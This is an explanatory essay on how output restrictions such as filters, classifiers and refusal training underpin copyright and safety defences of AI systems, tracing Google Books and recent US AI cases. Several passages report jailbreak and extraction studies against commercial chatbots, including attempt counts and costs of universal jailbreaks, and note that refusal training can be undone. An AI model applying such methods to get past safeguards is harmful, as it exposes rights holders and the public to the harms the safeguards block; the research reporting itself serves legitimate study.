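# Output restrictions as the basis for legal and safety claims about AI systems

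## What is an output restriction, and when does a claim depend on one?

An output restriction is a limit on what a deployed AI system will show users or do for them. For example, a chatbot might decline to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, or a coding assistant might withhold a suggestion that matches published code.

Many legal and safety arguments now depend on such limits. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from enormous collections of text that include copyrighted books and news articles, and they can reproduce parts of that text. They also pick up technical knowledge that a malicious person could use to build a weapon or break into a computer. Developers often defend such a model by arguing that the limits around it keep this material from users, whatever the model contains. There is a precedent from an older technology. In 2015, a US appeals court held that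 Google could scan whole books for its search service, partly because searchers saw only fragments. Whether the same argument works for language models now matters a great deal. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringing copyright.

### The model and the system around it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Given "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales will rate "time" as a very likely next word. A program builds an answer by repeatedly picking a word, adding it to the text and running the model again. The weights do not look like stored pages. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can locate a particular item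 in the weights and delete it like a row in a database.

Users of a commercial chatbot interact with a deployed system, not directly with the model's weights. The system is the model plus everything the developer has put between it and the user: the chat window, standing instructions added to each conversation, filters, and account rules. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) insist on distinguishing the model from the system because a model may contain a text that the system never releases. Open-weight models are a special case because anyone can download the weights and get the model without the developer's filters.

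A developer can place restrictions at several points between the prompt and the answer.

| Restriction | Place in the path | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter or classifier | Before the prompt reaches the model | Stops a request that looks prohibited |
| Refusal training | Inside the model, as it generates text | Makes a refusal the likely reply to certain requests |
| Length cap | During generation | Ends the answer after a set amount of text |
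| Text-matching filter | After generation, before display | Withholds an answer that closely matches protected text |
| Output classifier | After generation, before display | Withholds an answer that scores as prohibited |
| Rate cap | Across many requests from one account | Limits how much a user can collect over time |
| Blocked tool action | Between the model's proposed action and the outside world | Stops the action from taking effect |

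A classifier is a separate model that scores text, so it lets some prohibited material through and blocks some harmless requests, an error called a false refusal.

Refusal training is the only method in the table that alters the model's weights, but it still counts as an output restriction. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, reviewed methods that researchers have labelled "unlearning" and concluded that refusal training mainly changes when a model abstains from answering. It does not make the model equivalent to one that never saw the material. The review also cites experiments in which a little further training, or compressing the weights, restored information that a model had apparently lost.

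A filter that withholds pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise him, and its developer will probably have trained it on pictures of him. Bogen and colleagues use this example to show that a developer might remove a character from the model and still have to keep information about the character elsewhere in the system.

Output restrictions are one of several kinds of protection usually called safeguards. Others include customer identity checks, monitoring accounts for signs of misuse, and incident response plans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, calls it "defence-in-depth" when several independent safeguards are layered so that others remain if one fails.

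A growing number of AI systems produce actions as well as text. An AI agent pursues a goal by using tools to create files, act on websites and hand tasks to other agents. What such a system does matters at least as much as what it writes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as measures to stop users eliciting harmful "information or actions". Developers can restrict an agent's actions by blocking them directly. For example, a developer may let an agent draft an email but not send it, or run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot post to the internet or change files elsewhere. These restrictions also prevent the agent from doing jobs that require the blocked actions.

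### Memorisation, extraction, regurgitation and jailbreaks

Four terms describe what restrictions hold back and how it gets out.

*Memorisation* happens in training. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. For example, a model that can recite the fifty US states in alphabetical order has memorised the list. If a model draws Darth Vader falling off a bicycle in an English town, it must have combined things it learned from many images, because no such picture existed for it to copy. The difference is a matter of degree, so researchers have to choose how long and how exact a match must be to count as memorisation.

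*Extraction* is deliberately getting a model to output material it has memorised. In 2023 researchers typed the name "Ann Graham Lotz" into the image generator Stable Diffusion and obtained a slightly grainy copy of a photograph of her from its training data. Extraction is the usual evidence for memorisation, and a successful attempt proves that the material was in the model. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the material was absent, because the researchers may not have found the right prompt.

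*Regurgitation* is the reproduction of memorised text in ordinary use, whether or not the user sought it. For example, a student who asks a chatbot how a famous novel begins, with no intention of copying it, might receive the first page word for word. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a model reproduced text in ordinary use or because someone deliberately extracted it. When the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it showed long passages of its articles that ChatGPT had produced when given their opening lines. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts and that this was not typical use.

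A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a system to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a system may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions but answer the same request when it is disguised. Extracting copyrighted text does not always require a jailbreak. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems in the late summer of 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text of copyrighted books when the researchers asked directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak.

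Memorisation is thus a property of the model, while the other three are events that occur when somebody uses it. An output filter can prevent all three events without removing the memorised text from the model.

### Conditional claims

The argument that developers build on output restrictions has a standard form: *the deployment is acceptable because users cannot obtain X.* Here X might be the text of a novel or a method for making a nerve agent. Spelled out, it has three premises:

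1. The model holds X, or may hold it.
2. X does no wrong while it stays inside the system; the infringement or the danger begins when a user obtains it.
3. A particular restriction keeps users from obtaining it.

If all three hold, the deployment is acceptable as far as X is concerned. This kind of claim is a conditional claim, which means it says a deployment is lawful or safe but is true only while a named restriction works. The test is whether the claim would still be true if the restriction were switched off. A developer with a licence from the publisher to display a book in full would still be within the law without its text filter, so its claim to be lawful isn't conditional. Nor is a developer's claim to be safe from weapons misuse if its model is too weak to help anybody make a weapon, because that would still be true without its classifier.

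In one example, a developer concedes that its model may have memorised passages from copyrighted novels, but argues that any copying inside the system is lawful because readers never receive the passages. Cooper and Grimmelmann take no side on who should win the lawsuits, but they say that a company defending memorisation as internal copying must ensure that the copying stays internal. The defence also assumes that internal copying is lawful, which can be disputed. If the weights themselves count as an unlawful copy of the novel, the quality of the output filter makes no difference.

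The other example is knowledge of weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. In effect, they claimed that the model might be able to give such help but that the public could not get it. The second premise is much less controversial here, at least while the weights stay secure, because knowledge does no harm if nobody can get it. The claim therefore depends almost entirely on the third premise. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* calls misuse safeguards a "crucial component" of deploying advanced systems safely. It accompanies a worked example of a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

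The two instances also differ in how precisely X can be defined. A novel is a fixed string of words, so a computer can compare an answer with it. But the legal test for infringement is "substantial similarity", which courts judge case by case, and Bogen and colleagues note that no program can apply it in every case. Dangerous knowledge has no fixed wording. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a system told to forget bomb-making should block only step-by-step instructions or also the broadly relevant chemistry, and they treat this as a policy choice. A user might also assemble something harmful from answers that are each innocuous. The claim "users cannot obtain X" is therefore fairly definite for a novel but less so for a weapon, and a developer who makes it about a weapon ought to specify what X includes.

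### What "cannot" might mean

No developer can promise that an output restriction will never fail. The useful questions are how often it fails in ordinary use, how much effort a determined person needs to defeat it, and how bad a single failure is. The same restriction can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

**Frequency in ordinary use.** Companies hold most of the data because chats are private, but litigation has begun to make some of it public. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), an item from a site that tracks AI copyright cases, reports OpenAI's statement that its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or roughly one in 830,000. Abu-Fadel's *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding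 that 59,545 of 8.2 million Copilot chat logs, or about seven in a thousand, shared at least 16 words with the plaintiffs' news content. The second rate is about 6,000 times the first, but the products and measures differ, and each figure comes from a defendant that used it to support its case. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) used a looser measure and found a higher rate. When popular chatbots were given innocuous tasks such as writing a letter or a tutorial, up to 15% of the text they produced overlapped with snippets from the internet. Text by human writers on the same tasks overlapped far less.

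A low rate in chat logs may mean that the restriction works, but it may also mean that hardly anyone asked for the restricted material. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has argued in a lawsuit over song lyrics that normal people have no reason to ask a chatbot for lyrics they can find on free websites. If that is right, the logs would show few lyrics even without a filter.

Someone who wants restricted material, unlike a typical user, will keep trying and needs to succeed only once. A restriction should therefore be measured by the attempts, skill or money needed to get past it. For the first Harry Potter book, Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 attempts to jailbreak Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 to jailbreak GPT-4.1. For dangerous topics, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most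 prohibited requests in a domain. In tests in July 2026, the cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives a minimum cost for breaking those systems with the same methods but does not show that they are unbreakable.

People disagree about whether a deployer should be responsible for what determined attackers do with its system. AI companies have called such attacks a breach of their terms. Cooper and Grimmelmann draw a comparison with a card processor that loses customers' data to a hacker. The processor cannot excuse itself by saying the hacker was adversarial, because security engineers design systems with adversaries in mind. They leave open whether the law should hold AI companies to the same standard.

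**Severity.** A court can award damages to an author after a filter lets through a page of a novel, but no payment can undo the harm if a classifier lets through the missing step in a plan for a biological weapon. Severity also depends on what the failure adds to what people could already get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this addition marginal risk, the increase over the risk that existing models and other technologies pose. A leaked recipe that is already in chemistry textbooks adds little. A failure rate of one in a million might be a very good result for a filter on news articles, but it would be almost no basis for judging whether a system that could help someone start an epidemic is safe to release.

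## Why did limits on display matter in the Google Books ruling?

In October 2015, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled that Google could scan books without permission. Much of the court's reasoning depended on exactly what a searcher could see, and the judges did not treat the scanning as harmless in itself. AI developers still rely on the decision. Anthropic (2025), for example, cited it in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit that authors had brought over the company's copying of books.

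### What Google built

Google began the project in 2004. Large research libraries, including those of Harvard, Oxford and the University of Michigan, supplied the books. Google scanned each one from cover to cover, extracted the text and built an index of the words. By the time of the appeal it had scanned more than 20 million books. Most were non-fiction and out of print, but at least four million were still in copyright. Each library could download digital copies of the books it had supplied.

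Anyone could search the collection for free. The service listed the books that contained a word and how often it appeared in each. For many books it also showed the word in context, in short strips of the printed page that Google called snippets. The Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers, and several authors sued Google in 2005. They lost in the trial court in 2013 and appealed.

Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the Second Circuit's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015) opinion, described the limits on this display in detail.

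| Limit | Figure | Effect on a searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Snippet size | Usually an eighth of a page, or three lines of a 24-line page | Each result gives a sentence or two |
| Snippets per search | At most three from a book for each search term | A common word does not open up the whole book |
| Snippets per page | One for each search term | Only the first use of the term on a page appears |
| Fixed positions | Eight strips per page that never overlap | Searching for the last words of a snippet does not bring up the lines after it |
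| Fixed results | The same snippets for the same term, from any computer | Repeating a search gains nothing |
| Withheld snippets | One on every page, permanently | Every page has a gap |
| Withheld pages | One in every ten, permanently | Some passages never appear |
| Excluded types of book | No snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems | Nobody gets a whole definition, recipe or haiku |
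| Removal on request | Any book, through an online form available since 2005 | The rights holder can end the display |

Google's *Brief in Opposition*, a later filing in the Supreme Court, also mentions technical measures against automated downloading of snippets.

Every row of the table except the last describes a fixed rule that Google's software applied to every searcher. A withheld snippet stayed hidden no matter what the searcher typed.

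### The four fair use factors

Google did not deny copying the books. Its defence was fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying. The defendant has to prove it, and a court weighs four factors together:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. the amount and importance of the portion used, compared with the whole work;
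4. the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

Under the first factor, courts ask whether a use is "transformative", which roughly means that it serves a new purpose and does not simply replace the original. The judges readily found that the search function met this test, because a list of books that mention a word serves a different purpose from the books themselves. Snippets made the list more useful by showing how each book used the word. In Leval's example, someone interested in Einstein's theories finds a book with 39 mentions of "Einstein", and a snippet might show that Einstein is the author's cat. The display limits were secondary at this stage. Snippets counted in Google's favour unless they gave readers a substitute for the book, and the court left that question to the third and fourth factors. Google's profit motive did not outweigh the new purpose.

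The second factor made no difference. The court said that its view would have been the same if the plaintiffs' books had been fiction.

The third fair use factor, the amount copied, looked bad for Google, which had copied every word. The court held that a search service needs the whole text, because an index of half a book cannot reliably show whether a word appears in it. For the snippets, the court held that the amount copied mattered less than the amount "made accessible to a public" that might use it in place of the book. The case matters so much to AI developers because this reasoning allowed Google to hold a complete copy and still do well on the third factor, since the public saw so little of it. The judges added that the risk of substitution rises with the quantity of text a searcher can see and with her control over which parts she sees.

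The limits on display also mattered to the fourth factor, the effect on the market. The Second Circuit accepted that snippets would lose authors some sales. A student who needs the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio can read "1921" in a snippet and never buy the biography. But copyright does not protect facts, and the court required a "meaningful or significant effect" on the market, which an occasional lost sale would not show. The court also reasoned that hardly anyone would read a book through snippets, because collecting scattered snippets takes a great deal of labour and the book is fairly cheap. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc.*, a one-page summary for its fair use index, also connects the findings on both amount and market to the limited display.

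### The plaintiffs' own test

The authors' lawyers tried to show that the limits were weak. They employed researchers who spent weeks running many different word searches on the plaintiffs' books and collecting the snippets. The researchers never obtained as much as 16% of a book, and the snippets they collected were usually out of sequence and scattered through the text.

The Authors Guild's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2014) lists sample results for three books, which give some idea of the work involved, though it does not explain how they relate to the 16% figure. The sample from *Ball Four*, a baseball memoir by Jim Bouton, has 222 different snippets containing about 11,600 words, or about 52 words per snippet. The sample from Joseph Goulden's *The Superlawyers* has 220 snippets and about 9,700 words, and the one from Betty Miles's *The Trouble with Thirteen*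 has 61 snippets and about 1,760 words. At three snippets per search, the *Ball Four* sample would have taken at least 74 searches, even if no snippet had appeared twice.

The authors preferred another number. They said that Google made 78% of each book available for display, a figure that takes account only of the text Google withheld permanently. The court used the same figure for what was "theoretically accessible". The calculation is easy to redo, although the opinion does not set it out. Nine pages in ten are open, and on each of those pages seven snippets in eight are open:

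0.9 × 0.875 = 0.7875, or about 79%.

A 300-page book has 2,400 snippets, of which 1,890 could in principle be viewed. Seeing them all would take at least 630 searches, even if every search returned three new snippets. In practice it would take far more, because the searcher would have to find a suitable term for each snippet without knowing what it contained.

In his 2013 ruling, the trial judge, Denny Chin, described an "attacker" who uses a printed copy of the book to choose search words from one passage after another. Even this person would end up with a patchwork missing at least one snippet from every page and a tenth of the pages entirely. Someone with the book in hand and unlimited patience could therefore recover at most roughly 79% of the text. Hired researchers got less than 16% in weeks of work, which is at most about a fifth of the text that was available in principle.

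Most of the protection came from the labour of searching and the scattering of the results, and much less from the withheld pages and snippets. Judge Leval described this permanent blocking as "by no means the most important" of the obstacles.

He also thought the percentage could mislead. A service that revealed every word of a book in alphabetical order would show 100% of the words but be useless to a reader. Continuous text can be useful even at a much lower percentage, and the court expressly treated it differently. If searchers could get a coherent block amounting to 16% of a book, it said, that "would raise a very different question". This matters for chatbots because a language model that continues a memorised passage produces the words in reading order.

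The plaintiffs commissioned the test and wanted to recover as much text as they could, which makes the low result more convincing than a similar figure from Google would have been. But the test covered only their own books, and the opinion mentions no attempt to automate the searches. A programmer with a larger budget might have recovered more. Google's fixed display rules offered some reassurance, because anyone could calculate the most text they would ever release. No such maximum can be calculated for a filter that judges each AI answer separately and sometimes makes mistakes.

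### A ruling about one design

The Second Circuit repeatedly limited its conclusion to Google's service as it then existed. It concluded that snippet view, "at least as presently structured by Google", did not offer a significant substitute for the books. Later in the opinion, it qualified its conclusions in the same way with the phrases "presently constructed" and "presently designed".

The judges also said that the authors' claim "would be strong" if Google had made its digital copies of the books accessible to the public. Publishers already licensed Amazon and Google to show long excerpts of some books, and the court thought that showing so much text without a licence would most likely be infringement.

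The court found Google's display of text lawful as long as the limits on it worked. If Google had removed the cap on snippets or let readers page forward from each result, the decision would not have covered the new service. This condition applied only to the display of text. The court considered the search function lawful without snippets, so Google could have turned them off and kept search.

### Theft of the stored scans

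Limits on snippets do not prevent theft of the scans themselves. The Authors Guild argued that Google was "playing with fire" by keeping digital books on servers connected to the internet and by letting libraries download another 2.7 million copies. It pointed to the 2011 indictment of an activist accused of connecting a laptop to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network and downloading more than 4.8 million journal articles. The Guild said a single leak on that scale could devastate the market for books.

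The court treated the security of Google's stored scans as a separate question from display, and took it seriously. Someone who makes an otherwise fair use of a book might lose the defence by unreasonably risking the destruction of the book's value, even if they never intended the public to see the text.

The plaintiffs' evidence did not persuade the court that the scans were at risk of theft. Google showed that it kept them on computers isolated from public internet access, behind the same security that protected its own confidential information. The plaintiffs' own security expert had praised that security, and they could not identify any theft from the project. They relied on a 2012 filing in which Google warned investors that breaches could occur, but the judges considered the warning prudent and legally required. The libraries' contracts obliged them to take precautions, and the court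 called the risk that a library would fail to do so speculative.

Google had to produce enough evidence that the stored copies were protected to shift the burden of rebuttal to the authors, but it did not have to prove that theft was impossible. Its defence thus relied on both limits on display and security for the stored copies, and good evidence that the display limits worked was not evidence that the copies were secure. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to the security of the stored copies is the security of the model's weights.

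### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Authors Guild asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2015) argued first that an exact copy cannot be transformative unless the copier adds new expression. It cited a 2003 decision by another appeals court, the Third Circuit, against a company that had built a searchable database of two-minute clips from Disney films. Google replied that no appeals court required a change to the original, citing an earlier case in which a newspaper reprinted a photograph of a beauty pageant winner in a story about whether she should keep her title.

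The objection most relevant to output restrictions concerned the third fair use factor. The Guild complained that the judges had looked almost entirely at the text Google was "currently choosing to display" and had given little weight to the copying of whole books. It argued that the statute refers to the portion *used*, and that Google had used the whole of each book, including to improve its search business in ways that readers never saw. Google answered that the exclusive right to make copies is itself subject to fair use. It said that under Supreme Court precedent the question is whether the amount copied is reasonable for the purpose, and that a search index needs every word.

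The Guild was right that the decision depended on choices Google could reverse. That is a reason to read the ruling narrowly, and the judges had already confined it to the service as it then worked. The Guild's point about the wording of the statute is harder to dismiss. Limits on display can do little for a company under this factor if courts count what the company copies and exploits rather than what the public receives.

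The Authors Guild also argued that authors could have licensed their books for search, and that the court had ignored the harm from future imitators with weaker security. In 2003, Amazon had asked publishers for permission before showing customers up to 20% of a book. Google replied that such licences let people read substantial portions of a book, which snippet view did not, and that the authors had not produced evidence of a single lost sale in nearly ten years of litigation. In their depositions, the three individual authors had said either that they had lost no sales or that they knew of no harm to them.

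In its petition, the Guild repeated the claim that 78% of each book was available. Google answered that its technical limits defeated even "a persistent searcher struggling to win this case". The Guild also objected that the judges had never checked whether snippets could reveal the "heart" of a book, its most important part. This concern is fair in principle, because in 1985 the Supreme Court rejected a fair use defence for a magazine that took only about 300 words from a book, on the ground that they were the most important ones. But Google pointed out that the authors had given the trial court no evidence that snippets could reveal the heart of their own books.

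The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2016, which left the Second Circuit's ruling in force but did not endorse it.

### Less text and more text

Two other decisions by the same appeals court involved services that also copied everything and offered a keyword search. These services differed from Google Books in how much of the copied material they showed users.

In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the defendants were libraries that had pooled the scans Google made for them. Their public search tool reported where a word appeared in a book but displayed no text, and the court held that this was fair use. Two months before that decision, the authors suing Google had argued in their own appeal that Google did not need snippets because HathiTrust could run a search service without them. In its 2015 ruling, the Second Circuit agreed that displaying text made Google's case significantly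 different, so it examined the snippet limits closely. It still found that snippets helped people choose books without replacing the books.

HathiTrust did give the full text to one group, readers whose disabilities prevented them from using printed books. The court allowed that too, largely because publishers served these readers so little that there was hardly a market to harm. Showing someone an entire book can therefore be fair use if access is limited to people who could not have bought a version they could read.

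*Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) had the opposite outcome. TVEyes continuously recorded television and radio broadcasts and made them searchable by the words spoken. Its subscribers, mostly businesses and other organisations, paid about $500 a month and could watch clips of up to ten minutes. In 2015 a trial judge had found much of the service to be fair use, and the Authors Guild had cited his decision in its petition as a sign of where the law was heading. On appeal, Fox challenged the clips but not the search function, and won. The court accepted that the clips served a somewhat new purpose because they let subscribers find the coverage they wanted among a huge number of broadcasts. But TVEyes was showing subscribers practically all of the Fox material they wanted to see, and their willingness to pay suggested that Fox could have licensed the material itself.

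Comparing the length of an excerpt with the length of what a person wants is more useful than looking for a legal limit between Google's three lines of print and TVEyes's ten minutes of video. The cases differed in other ways, since TVEyes charged for its service and Google did not, and a news broadcast is a different kind of work from a book. Ten minutes is a small part of a day's television, but most news items are shorter than that, so the cap rarely withheld anything a subscriber was looking for. Google had avoided the same problem by showing no snippets from dictionaries and cookbooks.

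## How have US courts treated output restrictions in generative AI cases?

The Google Books ruling binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but judges elsewhere have borrowed its reasoning for language models. The main rulings so far come from trial judges in northern California. In the first two, both from June 2025, authors sued over the copying of their books for training but had no evidence that the models had given anyone a substantial part of those books. The judges could count the lack of copied output in the developers' favor without deciding how well an output restriction has to work. Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics say they do have such evidence, so the restriction itself is in dispute in their case.

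### Bartz v. Anthropic

Andrea Bartz, a novelist, and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had set out to collect "all the books in the world" and keep them "forever". It had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million pirated ones, then trained models on selections from the collection.

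Alsup judged each kind of copying separately. He held that training was fair use because it was highly transformative, and that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

The output restriction supported the holding on training. Anthropic had put software between the public and the model to screen prompts and answers, and the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had ever shown a user an infringing copy of their books. Alsup likened the software to Google's limits on snippets. He assumed, as the plaintiffs contended, that the models had memorised the books in compressed form, but he treated it as undisputed that users could not get the text.

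Because the authors did not contest the filter, nobody gave the judge its failure rate or the results of any attempt to get round it. The plaintiffs in the Google case had at least tested the snippet limits. Alsup limited his conclusion accordingly, writing that "this would be a different case" if Claude had given the public exact copies or "infringing knockoffs" of the authors' books. Later in the summer of 2025, Ahmed and colleagues jailbroke Claude 3.7 Sonnet and extracted most of a Harry Potter novel, so the record might have looked quite different if the authors had contested the filter.

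The filter did not help Anthropic defend its library of pirated books. Users never saw those copies, but the company still faced a trial on damages over them, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The settlement did not release claims about Claude's output. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's comparison with Google Books.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Alsup's order, in the same district. Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta had trained Llama to avoid repeating its training text. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make the model repeat that text, and never obtained more than about 50 words from any plaintiff's book.

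Chhabria thus had better evidence than Alsup, because someone had tried to extract the text. The evidence also concerned the model more than any system around it. Llama is an open-weight model, so the low result must have come from how Meta trained it and how little it had memorised of these books. A failed extraction does not prove that the text was absent, and this result does not cover books by other authors.

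Chhabria wrote that it would be "easier to conclude" that a model harms the market for books if it is "capable of regurgitating those books". The word "capable" could count against a developer whose model can reproduce a novel, even if a filter stops it from doing so. Chhabria did not have to decide whether to judge such a developer by the model or by the filtered system, because Llama had not reproduced the books.

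Chhabria was more worried about a harm that filters do not address. Generative AI, he wrote, could "flood the market with endless amounts of images, songs, articles, books, and more". A machine-written romance might take a sale from a human author even if it copies no one's sentences. He called this market dilution and expected it to win many cases for copyright owners. Meta won only because the thirteen plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence of it, and he stressed that his ruling covered only them.

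Alsup had rejected the same theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. If Chhabria is right, a developer could block every copied passage and still lose on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine for lawyers that showed users no copyrighted text. A user typed a legal question in plain language, and the system returned relevant passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which are free of copyright. There was nothing for an output restriction to block, so the case is a good test of how far the absence of copyrighted text in the output can, by itself, support a fair use defence.

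Ross's legal problem was how it had trained its system. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. A contractor working for Ross produced about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. Ross then trained its system on the memos to teach it which passages answer which questions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that the drafters had followed 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could deny the copying.

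Bibas ruled against Ross in February 2025, although he found that the third fair use factor, the amount copied, favoured Ross. He followed the reasoning in Google Books that this factor depends on how much the public receives, and Ross's users never received a headnote. Ross lost on purpose and market effect, which Bibas considered more important in this case. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), he found harm to the existing market for legal research and to a potential market for AI training data. It made no difference whether Thomson Reuters had used its headnotes to train its own tools.

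On appeal, Ross asked the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, to protect its internal use of headnotes for a search engine "that produced only non-infringing outputs", as *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a page on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, describes it. The court refused on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose much like Westlaw's, and it wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. It advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped customers would treat it as a substitute, and some law firms did switch.

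Keeping copied text out of its output was not enough for Ross to win, because that addresses only the complaint that readers can get the text without paying for it. Thomson Reuters objected that its editors' work had been used to build a rival product cheaply, which Ross would have done whether or not customers ever saw a headnote.

Dave Hansen criticized the decision in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), arguing that the court did "a disservice to fair use" and misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. The ruling also does not settle how courts should treat chatbots. Montgomery-Reeves pointed out that Ross's system was not generative AI, because it created no new expression. A chatbot's developer can argue that its model writes letters, fixes code and does other work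 that does not compete with any particular book. That argument is weaker when the chatbot performs the same service as the copied material, as music publishers say Claude does when someone asks it for lyrics.

### The Copyright Office's view

The US Copyright Office advises Congress on copyright but cannot bind the courts. Its May 2025 pre-publication report on generative AI training gave output restrictions, or "guardrails", some weight in a fair use defence. Copying whole works for training would normally count against a developer under the third fair use factor, but the Office thinks it counts less heavily when there are effective limits on the model's ability to output protected material from its training data.

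The Copyright Office's condition that the limits be effective goes further than *Bartz*, where the authors never disputed that the filter worked. The Office did not specify what failure rate it would accept. Like Chhabria, it saw "a serious risk of diluting markets for works of the same kind" as the training data. A developer with an excellent filter could therefore strengthen its fair use argument on the amount copied and still do badly on market harm.

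### Concord v. Anthropic

In October 2023, Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics, in a case that now covers 499 songs. They object both to training on the lyrics and to Claude's reproduction of them. A developer's output restrictions have been examined from more angles in this case than in any other US case.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The publishers sue in Tennessee; the case later moves to northern California |
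| January 2025 | Judge Eumi Lee approves an agreement that Anthropic will maintain its guardrails |
| March 2025 | Lee refuses to stop Anthropic training on lyrics and dismisses the claims about users' infringement, with permission to amend them |
| October 2025 | Lee allows the amended claims to proceed |
| March 2026 | The publishers ask her to rule for them without a trial |
| April 2026 | The publishers drop the claims about users' infringement; Anthropic asks for a ruling in its favour |
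| October 2026 | Lee hears argument on the 21st and the 30th |

Early in the case, Anthropic (2024) argued in its brief opposing an injunction that its guardrails made the music publishers' request to stop Claude reproducing lyrics moot, and that the publishers had themselves caused the outputs in their evidence. The two sides later settled this part of the dispute. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order* (2025) describes the guardrails as measures by which Anthropic "asserts that it seeks to prevent" infringing output, and the publishers did not concede that the measures worked.

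Anthropic promised to keep the guardrails on its existing models and to apply similar ones to new models. It could change them as long as it did not materially reduce their effectiveness. If the publishers reported a failure, Anthropic had to investigate and reply in writing, although it could reply that it would take no action. The agreement set no maximum failure rate or testing schedule. The standard was Anthropic's own earlier performance, and Lee approved the agreement without finding that this performance was good enough.

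The publishers' remaining request was for an injunction to stop Anthropic from using their lyrics for training while the case went on. Lee refused. She found the proposed order too broad and not necessary to prevent irreparable harm, according to a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* reports that she thought money could compensate the publishers if they won. The agreement had probably helped Anthropic, because it removed from the motion the harm that is easiest to picture, a person reading lyrics on Claude instead of on a licensed website.

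The publishers' main argument against relying on the guardrails is that Anthropic adopted them too late. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) refers to Anthropic's "after-the-fact adoption" of them. The publishers say their investigators asked Claude for the lyrics of all 499 songs and received exact or nearly exact copies every time. If those copies infringed, a filter Anthropic added or improved later cannot undo the infringement.

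The publishers also say the stronger guardrails still let lyrics through. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026) reports their claim that Claude kept producing lyrics after the suit began, including those of "White Christmas" and "Dog Days Are Over". They allege that Anthropic trained Claude to supply lyrics, citing a dataset in which the company's human reviewers preferred accurate lyrics to inaccurate ones.

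PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that it has long used guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them. Anthropic also says that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in evidence. The publishers answer that a company infringes by supplying a protected work to a plaintiff's investigator, just as it would by supplying it to any other customer, and they cite several earlier cases in support.

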